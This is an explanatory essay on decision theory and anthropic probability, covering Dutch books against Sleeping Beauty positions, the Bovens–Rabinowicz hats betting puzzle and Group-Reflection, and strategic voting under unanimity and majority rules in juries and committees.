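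Pittard objects to the probability of 1/3 given red and suggests that halfers look for a rule that keeps Beauty's probability at 1/2. Conitzer describes such a rule, which treats the present awakening as a random pick from all the awakenings in the run. But in the coloured rooms there are always two awakenings, so even this rule gives 1/3 to each sequence. He suggests that halfers might avoid this result by excluding grey rooms from the reference class, but he finds it hard to believe that Beauty's probabilities should depend on where the bookmaker offers bets.

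Beauty could also avoid the loss by denying that her choice in a white room is evidence about her choice in a black one. Conitzer considers this unreasonable without some special evidence about how she makes decisions. If you saw Kim being kind to a person on her left, you would expect her to be kind to people on her right too. Beauty doesn't have to be certain that her two choices will match. If she thinks they will match with probability *q*, accepting is better than refusing by 12*q* − 8 dollars, so the book works whenever *q* is above 2/3. Conitzer also adapts the bets to two people with a joint account, so the argument doesn't depend on memory loss.

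### What makes the loss certain

In each of these books, the expected loss comes from the waking bet. Accepting Briggs's waking bet at every awakening has an ex ante value of −$4.85. The Sunday bet is worth 15 cents and shifts money between heads and tails so that Beauty loses the same amount either way.

Anyone can turn an average loss on a fair coin into a sure loss. If Beauty's rules lead her to accept waking bets that bring in *h* dollars on heads and *t* dollars on tails, her average return is *m* = (*h* + *t*)/2. Suppose *m* is negative, and she is also offered a Sunday bet that pays (*t* − *h*)/2 on heads and (*h* − *t*)/2 on tails. The Sunday bet is fair, and with it her total is *m* whichever way the coin lands. Adding a payment smaller than |*m*| to both outcomes of the Sunday bet gives her a reason to accept it and still leaves her with a loss.

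So a sure loss of this kind proves that Beauty's two rules together lead her to act on a policy that she would have rejected on Sunday. This holds even if she knows exactly what the bookmaker is doing, but the argument is a more vivid form of the ex ante test. Someone who doesn't accept the ex ante standard has little reason to change their mind because a bookmaker has evened out the losses.

The result also doesn't show which rule is at fault, because the evidential thirder could avoid Briggs's book by changing either her probability or how she chooses. Avoiding a book is weak evidence that someone's beliefs are right, since a person who refuses every bet can't lose money.

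Briggs adds that some Dutch books reveal only "self-doubt". Suppose you know that a drug will distort your beliefs tomorrow. A bookmaker who also knows this can guarantee a profit by trading with you today and again tomorrow. Your distrust of tomorrow's beliefs is still consistent, and it would be foolish to adopt them today just to keep the bookmaker from profiting. A predictable change of belief also doesn't always expose you to a sure loss. On Sunday, a thirder knows that her probability for heads will be 1/3 when she wakes, but no fair bookmaker can profit from that if she uses causal decision theory.

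For similar reasons, the Dutch books against halfers don't show that ordinary updating is flawed. Milano argues in *Bayesian Beauty* that the Sleeping Beauty problem fits within a standard Bayesian framework, where the thirder's answer satisfies the usual principles of rationality.

### Planning to copy yourself

A rule can give bad advice without leading to a sure loss. In the lottery described earlier, you plan to copy yourself 1,000 times if a $10 ticket wins $100 for charity. An evidential chooser who uses SIA is about 91% confident of winning, so they value the plan at $91 and prefer it to donating the $10 directly, even though the plan raises only $1 on average. The example comes from a reader of *EDT with updating double counts*, Paul Christiano's post presenting the calculator bet.

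One ticket in a hundred wins, so this isn't a Dutch book. But the mistake is easier to see than in Briggs's book, because making copies after the draw can't affect which ticket wins. The chooser makes them only so that being in this state of mind will be evidence of having won. The reader thinks the case is close to decisive against combining SIA with evidential choice, and later reported that a similar scheme, with some added bets, works against SSA.

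### DiGiovanni's defence of updating

DiGiovanni's *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* argues that an agent who follows evidential decision theory may keep SIA, or SSA with a broad reference class, despite Briggs's Dutch book. The argument depends on what Beauty can do on Sunday.

Suppose she can bind herself then to accept or refuse each bet. She has nothing to update on yet, and she sees that accepting every bet would lose her $4.70. She therefore commits to taking the Sunday bet and refusing the other, a plan worth 15 cents on average. The bookmaker can't guarantee a profit from her, even though she updates and chooses evidentially.

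Suppose instead that she can't bind herself. When she wakes, the bookmaker offers the second bet, and by her present beliefs it is worth taking, whether or not she took the Sunday bet, which she can no longer change. DiGiovanni sees no reason for her to choose from Sunday's standpoint when she doesn't occupy it. The two bets are bad in combination, but she isn't being offered the combination. DiGiovanni cites as a precedent Hedden's defence of "time-slice rationality", the view that what it is rational to do now depends on your present state of mind and not on how your acts at different times fit together.

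A critic could object that if Beauty commits to acting as though she hadn't updated, she doesn't use the belief she claims to hold. DiGiovanni replies that a commitment makes some acts unavailable, and that believing tails is likely is consistent with being unable to bet on it.

Under this defence, a Beauty who can't commit still loses $4.70 for certain, and she could have predicted the loss. Her own method might prevent it, though, if the experiment were going to run again next week. If she expects to choose the same way then, accepting gains her 17 cents by her calculation for this week but costs her an expected $4.85 in the next round, about which she has no evidence yet. The rule is therefore harmful mainly in one-off cases, where people disagree most about whether the ex ante standard applies.

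The lottery is harder to answer this way. Adopting the copying plan is itself a commitment, and the chooser makes it using the inflated 91%, so being able to commit doesn't protect them as it protects Beauty. DiGiovanni discusses the general objection that evidential updaters will try to manage the news about who they are, and grants that this is counterintuitive. DiGiovanni replies that evidential choice has similar consequences in cases that don't involve counting observers, and that some of its supporters accept those consequences.

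The other half of the defence is DiGiovanni's point that one shouldn't choose a rule for belief by the bets it leads to. Nobody is certain which decision theory is correct. If Beauty should say 1/2 under evidential decision theory and 1/3 under causal decision theory, a Beauty who is undecided between them would have to adjust her probability for a coin toss each time she read a good argument about Newcomb's problem. One commenter agreed that this was bizarre but took it as a sign that something in the combination was wrong, not as a reason to keep both parts.

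Another commenter pointed out that agents who can modify themselves will want to stop updating, because committing early benefits them. Agents who don't update might then make most decisions in the long run, which would make it strange if updating were correct. DiGiovanni answers that those agents don't update because their earlier selves committed them not to, and that their behaviour is no guide for someone who hasn't made that commitment.

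### Do beliefs answer to betting?

Christiano denies that an evidential chooser needs an updated belief. In his view, the usual arguments for updating rely either on counting the observers who would see what you see or on showing how you must bet to avoid a Dutch book. He thinks these arguments establish how to act on an observation, but not that someone who cares about everyone equally should change the probabilities they use to calculate what to do. If "belief" means the odds at which you would bet, then beliefs are a result of the calculation rather than an input. Christiano compares this to how an evidential chooser can treat cause and effect as a useful description of good decisions without making it part of the theory.

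He still allows principles such as simplicity to guide the choice of prior. DiGiovanni asks why principles of good reasoning should apply to the prior but not to the rule for updating it. Someone who only ever made one decision, with no bookmakers and no long run, would still have reason to think some things more likely than others.

DiGiovanni also argues for updating without mentioning bets. The probability that you would observe something in a given world is the probability that you would exist there, multiplied by the probability that, if you did, you would be one of the observers who see it. If you could equally well have been any observer in that world, the second factor is the proportion of observers who see what you see. The first factor is harder to judge. The result is SSA if you were bound to exist in any world suited to you, and SIA if you were more likely to exist in worlds with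 more observers. Beauty's awakenings all look the same, so the second factor is 1 on both heads and tails, and the dispute is over whether two awakenings made "this one" twice as likely to occur. This shows exactly where the two sides disagree, but a halfer will still say that Beauty was going to be awake in either case.

Measuring accuracy instead of money doesn't settle it either. Briggs considers the Brier score, which penalises a forecast by the square of its distance from the truth. If Beauty gives heads a probability of *x* each time she wakes, her expected penalty depends on whether one adds up the penalties in a run or averages them:

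- Total: 1/2 × (1 − *x*)² + 1/2 × 2*x*², which is lowest at *x* = 1/3
- Average: 1/2 × (1 − *x*)² + 1/2 × *x*², which is lowest at *x* = 1/2

Briggs argues that causal choosers should use the total and evidential choosers should use the average, which gives the same two pairings again. This supports Christiano's suspicion that there is no neutral fact about accuracy that the betting odds are based on.

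Other arguments use neither bets nor scores. In *A Nightmare for Lewisian Halfers*, Ackermans (2026) imagines that Beauty has dreams, and that while dreaming she gives heads a probability of 1/2. Being woken today is then evidence against heads, which lowers her probability. For example, suppose she dreams on both days however the coin lands, and considers the four combinations of coin and day equally likely. Waking rules out the combination of heads and Tuesday, which leaves heads at 1/3. Ackermans gets below 1/2 using only principles that halfers like David Lewis accept, and reaches 1/3 by adding two assumptions about Beauty's beliefs while dreaming. If the argument works, Beauty has a reason for her probability that she could accept before choosing a decision theory.

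Even if beliefs were revised in response to results, experience might not correct the evidential updater. A reader of Christiano's post considers AI agents that learn by reinforcement, repeating whatever has brought them reward. Suppose 100 identical agents face the calculator bet many times, and each receives the group's total winnings as its reward. When the statement is true, 99 of them accept and each gains $99. When it is false, one accepts and loses $1,000. The reward averaged over all the agents who accepted is $88, because 99 agents experience each gain and only one experiences each loss. The agents therefore learn to accept, even though the group loses an average of $450.50 per statement.

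Christiano's approach seems to have an awkward consequence of its own, that you should also disregard mathematical proofs. Suppose two unrelated statements are each 50% likely to be true. Two copies of you each try to prove a different statement, and each succeeds if that statement is true. Once you prove yours, the probability that both are true rises from 25% to 50%. Now suppose you can bet that both are true. If you treat the other copy's bet as linked to yours, you will count two winning bets if both statements are true and one losing bet if only yours is. You would then risk up to $2 to win $1, even though your chance of winning is only 50%.

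Working from the prior avoids this, and the proof still affects the decision because only a copy that has one places the bet. The policy "bet if you have proved your statement" wins $1 for each of two copies with probability 1/4, and loses the stake for one copy with probability 1/2. It is therefore worth adopting only if the stake is less than $1. The same limit applies to a single bet made with an ordinary 50% belief.

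## Betting when each member of a group sees something different

The philosophers Luc Bovens and Wlodek Rabinowicz devised a set of bets that seems to guarantee a loss for three people who differ only in what they can see. The three never forget anything, bet with shared money and trust one another's reasoning.

Alice, Bob and Carol each put on a hat in the dark. A separate fair coin toss decided whether each hat was black or white. When the lights come on, each player can see the other two hats but not their own. They can't confer at any stage, and any of them may bet the group's money. Six of the eight equally likely combinations include both colours, so in the dark everyone should be 75% confident that the hats are mixed.

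Once the lights are on, at least one player must see two hats of the same colour. Suppose Alice sees two black hats. The hats are mixed only if hers is white, so her probability that they are mixed should now be 50%.

A bookie who knows no more than the players sells the group one ticket for $3 while it is still dark. The ticket pays $4 if the hats are mixed, which is a fair bet at 75%. After the lights come on, the bookie offers to buy a ticket of the same kind for $2, which is a fair price at 50%. Any player can step forward to sell it, and if several do, the bookie picks one at random. If someone sells, the group's results are:

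| | Hats mixed | Hats all alike |
|---|---|---|
| First ticket (the group buys) | +$1 | −$3 |
| Second ticket (the group sells) | −$2 | +$2 |
| Total | −$1 | −$1 |

In *Four Brides for Twelve Brothers*, Bovens (2006) credits the idea to an email from Rabinowicz and retells it as a fable about a mother who raises her daughters' dowries by betting with their suitors. The scheme works in the fable, but in *The Puzzle of the Hats*, Bovens and Rabinowicz (2010) conclude that it doesn't, because a rational player acting for the group won't sell the second ticket.

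### Why Alice should hold back

Alice's 50% is correct. In 800 rounds, the hats are mixed about 600 times, and each time one player sees a matching pair. The hats are all the same colour about 200 times, and each time all three players see a matching pair. That makes 1,200 sightings of a matching pair, half of them when the hats are mixed. Players who see one hat of each colour know that selling would lose money, so they stay where they are. So only one player has a decision to make when the hats are mixed, but all three do when the hats are the same colour.

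The bookie buys only one ticket, however many deciders there are. If everyone who sees a matching pair steps forward, the sale is worth:

- Before the lights come on: 0.75 × −$2 + 0.25 × $2 = −$1
- After Alice sees a matching pair: 0.5 × −$2 + 0.5 × $2 = $0

The second sum double counts, as Ruth's did, and makes a policy that costs the group an average of $1 a round look harmless.

Bovens and Rabinowicz argue against the policy differently, keeping the 50% probability and holding the other players' policies fixed. Suppose Bob and Carol each step forward if they see a matching pair. If Alice steps forward too, the bookie gets a ticket whatever the colours are, and the group can expect $0. If she holds back and the hats are mixed, nobody sells, because Bob and Carol each see two colours. If she holds back and the hats are all alike, Bob and Carol step forward and the group wins $2 without her.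 Holding back is therefore worth 0.5 × $0 + 0.5 × $2 = $1, so stepping forward every time is not an equilibrium.

Bob and Carol can use the same argument, and if all three hold back, nobody wins the $2. Suppose instead that each of the others steps forward with probability *p* on seeing a matching pair. Stepping forward is still worth $0 to Alice, and holding back is worth *p*(2 − *p*) dollars, which is more than $0 unless *p* is 0. Therefore, in the only equilibrium where all three follow the same policy, nobody steps forward. If Alice alone stepped forward, she would neither gain nor lose on average.

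In *Bets on Hats*, Bovens and Rabinowicz (2011) corrected one part of this analysis, which had assumed that players who see two colours hold back. Without that assumption, another equilibrium is for everyone to step forward whatever they see. Nobody can prevent the sale alone, so nobody gains by holding back. But if there is any chance that the other two won't step forward, a player who knows that the hats are mixed should hold back. Game theorists call an equilibrium *trembling-hand perfect* if it survives small mistakes of this kind. The equilibrium in which everyone always steps forward fails this test, while the one in which nobody steps forward passes it. The bookie therefore can't count on buying the second ticket.

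### A belief of 50% and a price of $3

To explain why Alice shouldn't bet at her *credence*, or degree of belief, Bovens and Rabinowicz consider what would happen if everyone did. If the hats were mixed, Alice would be the only one to step forward, and the bookie would be certain to take her offer. If they were all alike, she would be one of three, and the bookie would take her offer one time in three. By Bayes' rule:

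- Probability that the hats are mixed, given that the bookie takes Alice's offer: (0.5 × 1) / (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1/3) = 0.75

At 75%, a fair price for the ticket is $3, and the bookie offers only $2. So Alice should still believe the hats are 50% likely to be mixed, but she shouldn't sell at the price that matches this belief.

If everyone with a matching pair steps forward, the bookie buys exactly one ticket a round. Alice sells it in a third of the rounds with mixed hats and a third of the other rounds, so she learns nothing about the hats from being the seller, and the figure returns to 75%. Similarly, the assistant in the ten-person problem learned nothing about the coin when the organiser named one decider at random.

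In *A Dutch Book for Group Decision-Making?*, Bovens and Rabinowicz (2009) offer an everyday comparison. A friend is driving to town in the morning and could place a bet for you that it will snow at noon. You think snow is 50% likely. The friend's car always starts after a mild night, but it starts only one time in three after the kind of cold night that comes before snow. Your friend can place the bet only if the car starts, and in that case the chance of snow is 25%. So you shouldn't ask for a bet at even odds, even though your forecast is still 50%.

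The example matters to philosophers because many of them, following Frank Ramsey in the 1920s, have identified a person's credence with their *betting rate*, the ratio of price to prize at which the person would be equally willing to buy or sell a bet. Ramsey warned that proposing a bet could change the opinion it was meant to measure. For example, a bookie's offer may suggest that the bookie knows something, or a large bet on giving up smoking may strengthen the smoker's resolve. Rabinowicz and Eriksson (2014), in *Betting Interpretation and the Problem of Interference*, state the general rule that the most you should pay for a bet depends on how likely you think you would be to win if you made it, given that you have the opportunity. For instance, you may be confident of falling asleep tonight, but lie awake if you have money on it.

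In the hats puzzle, the link between the colours and the bookie's acceptance disappears in equilibrium. If Alice expects nobody else to step forward, she knows that the bookie would take her offer whether or not the hats were mixed. Her credence that they are mixed, given that the bookie takes it, is then 50% again, and $2 is exactly fair. Bovens and Rabinowicz therefore present their argument as a *reductio* of the assumption that all the players bet at their credences, because if they all did, each would have a reason not to.

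The 75% suits a player who keeps her own winnings better than it suits one who acts for the group. If everyone with a matching pair steps forward, a self-interested Alice loses $2 half the time and wins $2 one time in six, an average loss of about 67 cents. She would need a price of at least $3. An Alice who acts for the group doesn't care whose offer the bookie takes. If she is sure that Bob and Carol will step forward whenever they see a matching pair, her own offer changes the result only when the hats are mixed, and then it costs the group $2. She should therefore hold back, even at a price of $3.

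### Replies to the diagnosis

Few philosophers have replied in print. PhilArchive lists only three works that cite the 2010 paper, and Rabinowicz co-wrote all three.

In *The puzzle of the hats*, a post on his blog, the philosopher Schwarz denies that credences and betting rates differ here. He argues that if Alice steps forward, she sells a ticket for $2 only if the bookie chooses her, and that by her own 50% credence this conditional sale is worth −67 cents. If the bookie dealt with every willing player, his sure profit would vanish. The group would buy three tickets in the dark, then sell one if the hats were mixed and three if they were all alike. It would gain $1 in the first case and lose $3 in the second, so its expected gain would be zero.

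A commenter on the blog recognised this as the winner's curse. The highest bidder at an auction has often overestimated what the item is worth, so sensible bidders estimate its value on the assumption that their bid will win.

Schwarz and the authors agree about Alice's credence and about what she should do. They mostly disagree about whether "the bet" means the ticket or the chance to sell it. But Schwarz's 67 cents is Alice's own expected loss. If she counts the group's whole result, as the puzzle requires, her 50% credence gives an expected result of $0, and she needs either the equilibrium argument or the ex ante calculation to see why she should hold back.

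In the 2010 conference paper *Why Betting Odds and Credences Come Apart*, Rees treats the three players as making a single decision, because they are equally rational and will all choose alike. On this view, they should ask for at least $3 while keeping their credence at 50%. This matches the ex ante calculation for a group that must either always step forward or never do so.

### A better offer, and choice over time

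The players have more options than that, which matters when the bookie raises the price. Suppose the offer for the second ticket is $2.67, two-thirds of the possible payout. The bookie would still be sure of a 33-cent profit if someone always sold. But everyone holding back is no longer an equilibrium, because a lone seller with a matching pair can expect to gain 67 cents. Everyone stepping forward isn't an equilibrium either, because one player who held back would raise the group's expected gain from 67 cents to $1.33.

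Two kinds of equilibrium remain. Either one particular player steps forward on seeing a matching pair and the others never do, or each player steps forward with a probability of about 0.29. The table compares these policies from Alice's point of view:

| What players do on seeing a matching pair | Value after Alice sees one | Ex ante value |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody steps forward | $0 | $0 |
| Everyone steps forward | $0.67 | −$0.33 |
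| Each steps forward 29% of the time | $0.67 | $0.14 |
| Only Alice steps forward | $0.67 | $0.33 |

After the update, the last three policies look equally good to Alice, although one of them loses money. Refusing every price below $3 would avoid that loss but give up the 14 cents that the group can make by randomising. This is another case in which the best shared policy, here the 29% rate, is an equilibrium. If the players kept their own winnings instead, each would step forward about 63% of the time, and their average gain would fall to zero. Bovens and Rabinowicz compare this to fishermen who put so many boats to sea that they barely make a living.

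They also compare the policies with three ways of planning for a future self whose wishes will change. Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens' song and survive, but he knows it will make him want to jump into the sea. A *naive* chooser ignores this, sails on unbound and drowns. A *resolute* chooser decides not to jump and sticks to it. A *sophisticated* chooser predicts that he would jump and ties himself to the mast. In the hats puzzle, naive players all step forward because the price looks good. Resolute players agree beforehand on who will sell. Sophisticated players can't make an agreement, so they allow for what the others will do and randomise. Resolute choice does best in both settings and naive choice worst.

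Bovens and Rabinowicz concede that the comparison with Ulysses isn't perfect. Ulysses only has to predict what he will do later, but the players are all trying to predict one another. Resolute choice also requires willpower from Ulysses, while the players need a chance to talk before the lights come on.

### Does Beauty's betting rate differ from her credence?

Like Arntzenius, the philosophers Darren Bradley and Hannes Leitgeb argued in 2006 that Sleeping Beauty can believe that heads has a probability of 1/2 and still bet as if it were 1/3. In one of their examples, you can bet on heads, but if the coin lands heads, someone will secretly replace your money and the bookie's with fakes. You should still think the probability of heads is 1/2, but you should refuse to bet on it at even odds, because you would win fake money if the coin landed heads and lose real money if it landed tails.

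Bovens and Rabinowicz accept this example but deny that Beauty's situation is similar. With the forged money, the coin affects whether the bet in front of you is real. In the hats puzzle, if everyone steps forward, the colours affect whether Alice can make a sale. But any bet Beauty receives on waking is real, whichever way the coin landed. The coin affects only how many bets she will receive, so Bradley and Leitgeb's argument works only for an evidential chooser.

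A thirder who chooses evidentially will bet on heads at a rate of 1/5, rather than 1/2 or 1/3. If she accepts a bet that costs $10 and pays $50 on heads, she assigns probability 1/3 to winning $40 once and 2/3 to losing $10 twice, so she expects to break even. Of the two pairings that avoid a sure loss, Bovens and Rabinowicz prefer the causal thirder because they assume that a halfer must raise her credence in heads to 2/3 on learning that it is Monday, though a double halfer stays at 1/2.

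### Group-Reflection

A bookie can also exploit a person who violates *Reflection*, a principle that the philosopher Bas van Fraassen defended. Under this principle, given that your future credence in something will be at most some number, your present credence in it should be no higher than that number. Alice satisfies the principle because her credence in the dark is 75%, the average of the 50% and 100% that she is equally likely to end up with.

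In their 2011 paper, Bovens and Rabinowicz consider extending the principle to a group. According to the extended version, *Group-Reflection*, given that some member's future credence will be at most a certain number, every member's present credence should be no higher than that number. The players in the hats game violate this, because they all know that someone's credence will soon be 50%, yet they are right to keep theirs at 75%. "Alice will see a matching pair" differs from "someone will see a matching pair" in the same way that "Ruth is a decider" differs from "someone is a decider".

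In the ten-person problem, nobody can follow Group-Reflection. Everyone knows that after the organiser has told people their roles, at least one person will give tails a probability of 10% and at least one will give heads a probability of 10%. The principle would therefore require all ten to give each result a probability of no more than 10% beforehand, but the two probabilities must add up to 100%.

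Bovens and Rabinowicz suggest a restricted version, in which you should defer only to someone who started with the same priors as you, reasons well, and will have all your present evidence and everything the other reliable members will know. Alice doesn't qualify, because Bob and Carol can see her hat and she can't.

They also show how a bookie could try to profit from any group that violates the unrestricted principle. The scheme works if only one member could ever accept the second bet, since that person doesn't have to consider what other possible sellers will do. David Christensen described a similar case involving a married couple. The husband thinks there is a 25% chance of rain, and his wife thinks there is a 50% chance. By betting against rain with her and for rain with him, a bookie can guarantee a gain of $1 from their joint funds. Christensen argued that spouses don't have to agree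 about the weather despite this sure loss, and that a sure loss from bets at different times likewise doesn't show that one person's beliefs have to agree over time.

Bovens and Rabinowicz answer that a sure loss shows something is wrong, but not which principle would fix it. A bookie could also exploit someone who was only 95% confident of a logical truth, but that wouldn't support a rule that everyone should be 90% confident of it. Easwaran and Stern, in *Diachronic and Interpersonal Coherence*, hold that people have a reason to make their beliefs fit together when they share a goal and can coordinate their actions. If they can't share enough information to do this fully, they should come as close as they can. The hats players share a goal, but the rules stop them from telling each other what they see. If Bob could tell Alice whether he saw a matching pair, she would know whether the hats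 were mixed.

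## Voting as if your vote decides

Jurors who vote by secret ballot are in much the same position as the hats players. They all want the right verdict, each has a private impression of the evidence, and nobody knows how the others are voting. A vote has no effect unless it is pivotal, meaning that it decides the outcome. The standard method in voting theory is therefore that a voter should suppose their vote is pivotal, ask what would probably be true in that case, and choose the vote that would be best if it were. This supposition is narrower than what Ruth learned, because she knew only that her answer would contribute to the outcome, while a juror supposes that their vote will settle it.

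### Twelve jurors and a unanimity rule

Suppose twelve jurors convict a defendant if they all vote guilty and acquit otherwise. Before the trial, the defendant is as likely to be guilty as innocent. Each juror gets a *signal*, an overall impression of guilt or innocence, which is right 80% of the time, independently of the other jurors' signals. The jurors want to convict if guilt is more likely than innocence. They vote *sincerely* if each votes according to their own signal.

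Nora, one of the jurors, has an innocent signal. Taken alone, it makes innocence 80% likely. But if the others vote sincerely, her vote matters only when all eleven of them have voted guilty, which means that all eleven have guilty signals. Each of those multiplies the odds of guilt by 4, and her own signal divides them by 4:

- Odds of guilt if Nora is pivotal: 4¹¹ / 4 = 4¹⁰, or 1,048,576 to 1

She should therefore vote guilty. Every other juror with an innocent signal can work this out too, so sincere voting is not an equilibrium.

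Counting trials gives the same answer. In a million trials where Nora has an innocent signal, the defendant is guilty in 200,000. The other eleven jurors all vote guilty in about 17,180 of those, and in those trials her guilty vote turns a wrong acquittal into a correct conviction. The defendant is innocent in the other 800,000, but eleven jurors so rarely all have misleading signals that her guilty vote would convict an innocent person only about once in 61 million trials where she has an innocent signal.

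This doesn't mean jurors should ignore their signals. If they all voted guilty whatever they thought, the other eleven votes would give Nora no evidence about the defendant. She would always be pivotal, her own signal would be her only evidence, and she should vote innocent. Bovens and Rabinowicz (2009) treat this as the same formal problem as the hats with the better offer. A single juror who votes innocent secures an acquittal, just as a single player who steps forward secures a sale, and in both cases the participants have to randomise if they can't confer.

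Suppose jurors with a guilty signal always vote guilty, and those with an innocent signal vote guilty with probability *s*. A juror then votes guilty with probability 0.8 + 0.2*s* if the defendant is guilty and 0.2 + 0.8*s* if the defendant is innocent. For Nora to be willing to randomise, the other eleven votes must exactly balance her own signal:

- ((0.8 + 0.2*s*) / (0.2 + 0.8*s*))¹¹ = 4

This gives an *s* of about 0.81, so about four out of five jurors who privately think the defendant is innocent vote to convict. The table compares the results with those under a rule that requires seven of twelve votes to convict.

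| Rule and behaviour | Innocent defendants convicted | Guilty defendants acquitted | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimity, sincere voting | 1 in 244 million | 93% | 53% |
| Unanimity, equilibrium | 14% | 37% | 74% |
| Seven of twelve, sincere voting | 0.4% | 2% | 99% |

Under the seven-vote rule, Nora is pivotal when six of the others have voted guilty and five innocent. Her innocent signal brings the odds back to even, so she has no reason to depart from sincere voting.

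Feddersen and Pesendorfer (1998), in *Convicting the Innocent*, used a model of this kind to show that requiring unanimity can lead to a high probability of both convicting the innocent and acquitting the guilty, and that a larger jury may convict more innocent people. This contradicts the common belief that unanimity protects the innocent but acquits more of the guilty. With the signals above, the equilibrium probability of convicting an innocent defendant is 8% for three jurors, 12% for six and 14% for twelve, and it approaches 16% as the jury grows. *Feddersen and Pesendorfer meet Ellsberg* calls the failure of this probability to approach zero the "Jury Paradox".

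A stricter standard of proof reduces wrongful convictions but doesn't stop jurors from voting against their signals. If jurors want to convict only when they are at least 90% sure, those with a signal of innocence vote guilty about 58% of the time. The jury then convicts 0.7% of innocent defendants and acquits 65% of guilty ones.

### Why the juror may update

Nora can go on believing that the defendant is probably innocent. The million-to-one odds are what she should believe on the supposition that everyone else has voted guilty, and with sincere jurors that happens in only 1.7% of the trials in which she has an innocent signal. In the rest, someone else has voted innocent and her vote makes no difference. As Esponda and Vespa (2012), in *Hypothetical Thinking and Information Extraction*, put it in general terms, the gain from voting one way and not the other is:

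- The probability of being pivotal × the expected gain if pivotal

The first factor is never negative, so the second alone determines which vote is better. Nora can therefore ignore the cases in which she isn't pivotal, just as the randomly drawn decider could ignore those in which her answer didn't count.

Nora also changes only her own vote. She uses the other jurors' strategies to work out what eleven guilty votes would mean, but she doesn't suppose that they will vote differently if she does. If she thought her secret ballot caused them to change their votes, she would be making the kind of mistake behind the voter's illusion. Treating her vote only as evidence of how they vote would also cause trouble.

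Suppose Nora assumes that everyone who gets an innocent signal is bound to use the same *s* as she does, and she chooses the *s* that looks best given her own 20% probability that the defendant is guilty. She will settle on about 0.67 instead of 0.81. If all the jurors do this, correct verdicts fall from 74% to 71%. Nora makes Ruth's error on a smaller scale by leaving out trials in which she has a guilty signal and others have innocent ones. Her choice affects those trials too, and the defendant is more often guilty in them.

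Holding the other jurors' policies fixed avoids this. By McLennan's theorem, the best policy the jurors can share is an equilibrium, here the one at 0.81. Voting against one's signal therefore helps the group under a unanimity rule, since sincere voting would produce correct verdicts only 53% of the time. The jurors do worse than under the seven-vote rule because they must be unanimous but can't talk to each other.

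### Choosing a rule that lets people be sincere

In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet showed that if each voter is more likely to be right than wrong, and their errors are independent, a majority becomes more reliable as the group grows. In 1996 the political scientists David Austen-Smith and Jeffrey Banks pointed out that this assumes people vote sincerely, meaning for the option their own information favors. They found that voters don't generally have reason to do this, even if they all want the same outcome. Sincere voting is an equilibrium when the group uses the voting rule that would be best if everyone voted sincerely, but it may not be under other rules, including simple majority.

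An example from Bovens and Rabinowicz shows how majority rule can fail. The members of an expedition to the Congo each search a forest for okapis, which are shy but hard to mistake for anything else. They then vote separately on whether okapis live there, and if a majority votes yes, a study gets funded. The gain from funding the study if there are okapis equals the loss if there aren't.

Suppose there are five members and the prior odds that the forest has okapis are even. Each member has a 30% chance of seeing an okapi if there are any, and a 1% chance of imagining one if there aren't. A member who has seen nothing should think okapis are 41% likely, so the sincere vote is no. But if the others vote sincerely, that member is pivotal only when two of the other four have reported an okapi. Two sightings are such strong evidence that the odds are then about 318 to 1 in favour of okapis.

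If everyone voted yes for this reason, the vote would be worthless. In equilibrium, members who have seen nothing vote yes about 29% of the time. The group then decides correctly 67% of the time, compared with 58% if everyone votes sincerely.

The expedition could do much better by requiring fewer yes votes than a majority, as Bovens and Rabinowicz suggest, since a sighting is more reliable than a failure to see anything. If a single yes is enough, the group is right 89% of the time, and sincere voting is an equilibrium. A member's vote then decides the outcome only when nobody else has seen an okapi. This makes okapis less likely, so a member who has seen nothing can safely vote no. A member who has seen one should still vote yes, because the odds are about 7.5 to 1 in favour of okapis.

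Where the group can't change the rule, Bovens and Rabinowicz argue for "mendacity", their term for a tendency to report something other than what one observed. The members might instead describe this as voting on all their evidence. Someone who has seen nothing and votes yes deceives nobody if everyone understands that a vote is a choice of action and doesn't have to report what the voter saw.

### Mistrials, discussion and shared mistakes

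In actual juries, unlike in the model, a single innocent vote doesn't usually acquit the defendant. Povilonis (2026) notes that in 49 American states the verdict in a serious criminal case has to be unanimous, whether the jury convicts or acquits. If the jurors can't agree, the result is a hung jury.

*In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (Coughlan, 2000) defends the unanimity rule by taking account of mistrials and communication between jurors. When mistrials are possible, Nora's vote is also pivotal if the other eleven have voted innocent, because an innocent vote would complete an acquittal and a guilty vote would hang the jury. In a million trials in which she has an innocent signal and the others vote sincerely, the other eleven all vote guilty about 17,200 times and all vote innocent about 68,700 times. By voting guilty, she would turn the 17,200 mistrials into correct convictions,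 but also the 68,700 correct acquittals into mistrials.

Suppose she considers a mistrial better than a wrong verdict and worse than a right one, by the same amounts whether the defendant is guilty or innocent. Then she should vote innocent. By the same reasoning, a juror with a guilty signal should vote guilty, so sincere voting is an equilibrium after all.

Sincere jurors who didn't talk would fail to agree in 93% of trials, so this defence also works only if the jurors deliberate. Jurors who share the same aim have no reason to hide their signals. If they report seven innocent signals and five guilty ones, all twelve should put the odds at 16 to 1 for innocence, and they can acquit unanimously. Nora doesn't have to guess what the others saw by imagining that she is pivotal, because they have told her. But jurors may want different levels of certainty before they convict. One who needs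 very little might exaggerate the evidence of guilt to persuade the rest, which would give them reason to discount what that juror said.

The million-to-one odds also depend heavily on the signals being independent. *When Consensus Acquits* notes that formal work on verdicts has usually assumed independence, which makes each additional guilty vote further evidence of guilt. The paper considers courts where someone may control the judges, so a unanimous conviction is no longer trustworthy. The Sanhedrin, the ancient Jewish court, had a rule that fits this concern. If the judges voted unanimously to convict, the defendant was acquitted.

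Even a small risk of a shared mistake changes Nora's calculation. Suppose there is a 1% chance that something, such as a persuasive but dishonest witness, has led all the other jurors to vote guilty whether or not the defendant did it. The probability of eleven guilty votes is then about 9.5% if the defendant is guilty and 1% if not. Combined with Nora's innocent signal, these votes make the odds of guilt only about 2.4 to 1. A juror who convicts whenever guilt is more likely than innocence would still convict, but the odds fall far short of a 90% standard. Jurors can still reason as if their vote decides, but the result is only as reliable as their account of why the others might all vote guilty.

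### The swing voter's curse

Pivotal reasoning can also give people a reason not to vote, even if voting takes no time, effort or money. Feddersen and Pesendorfer described this effect in 1996 and called it the *swing voter's curse*. Suppose a committee of three has to choose between A and B. One member is an expert who knows which is right, and the other two know only that A is right 60% of the time. If both non-experts vote for A, A always wins and the committee is right 60% of the time.

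If one uninformed member expects the other to vote for A, the first member's vote matters only when the expert votes for B, because A wins anyway if the expert votes for A. When the expert votes for B, B is right, so voting for A can only do harm. If both uninformed members abstain, the expert decides and the committee is always right.

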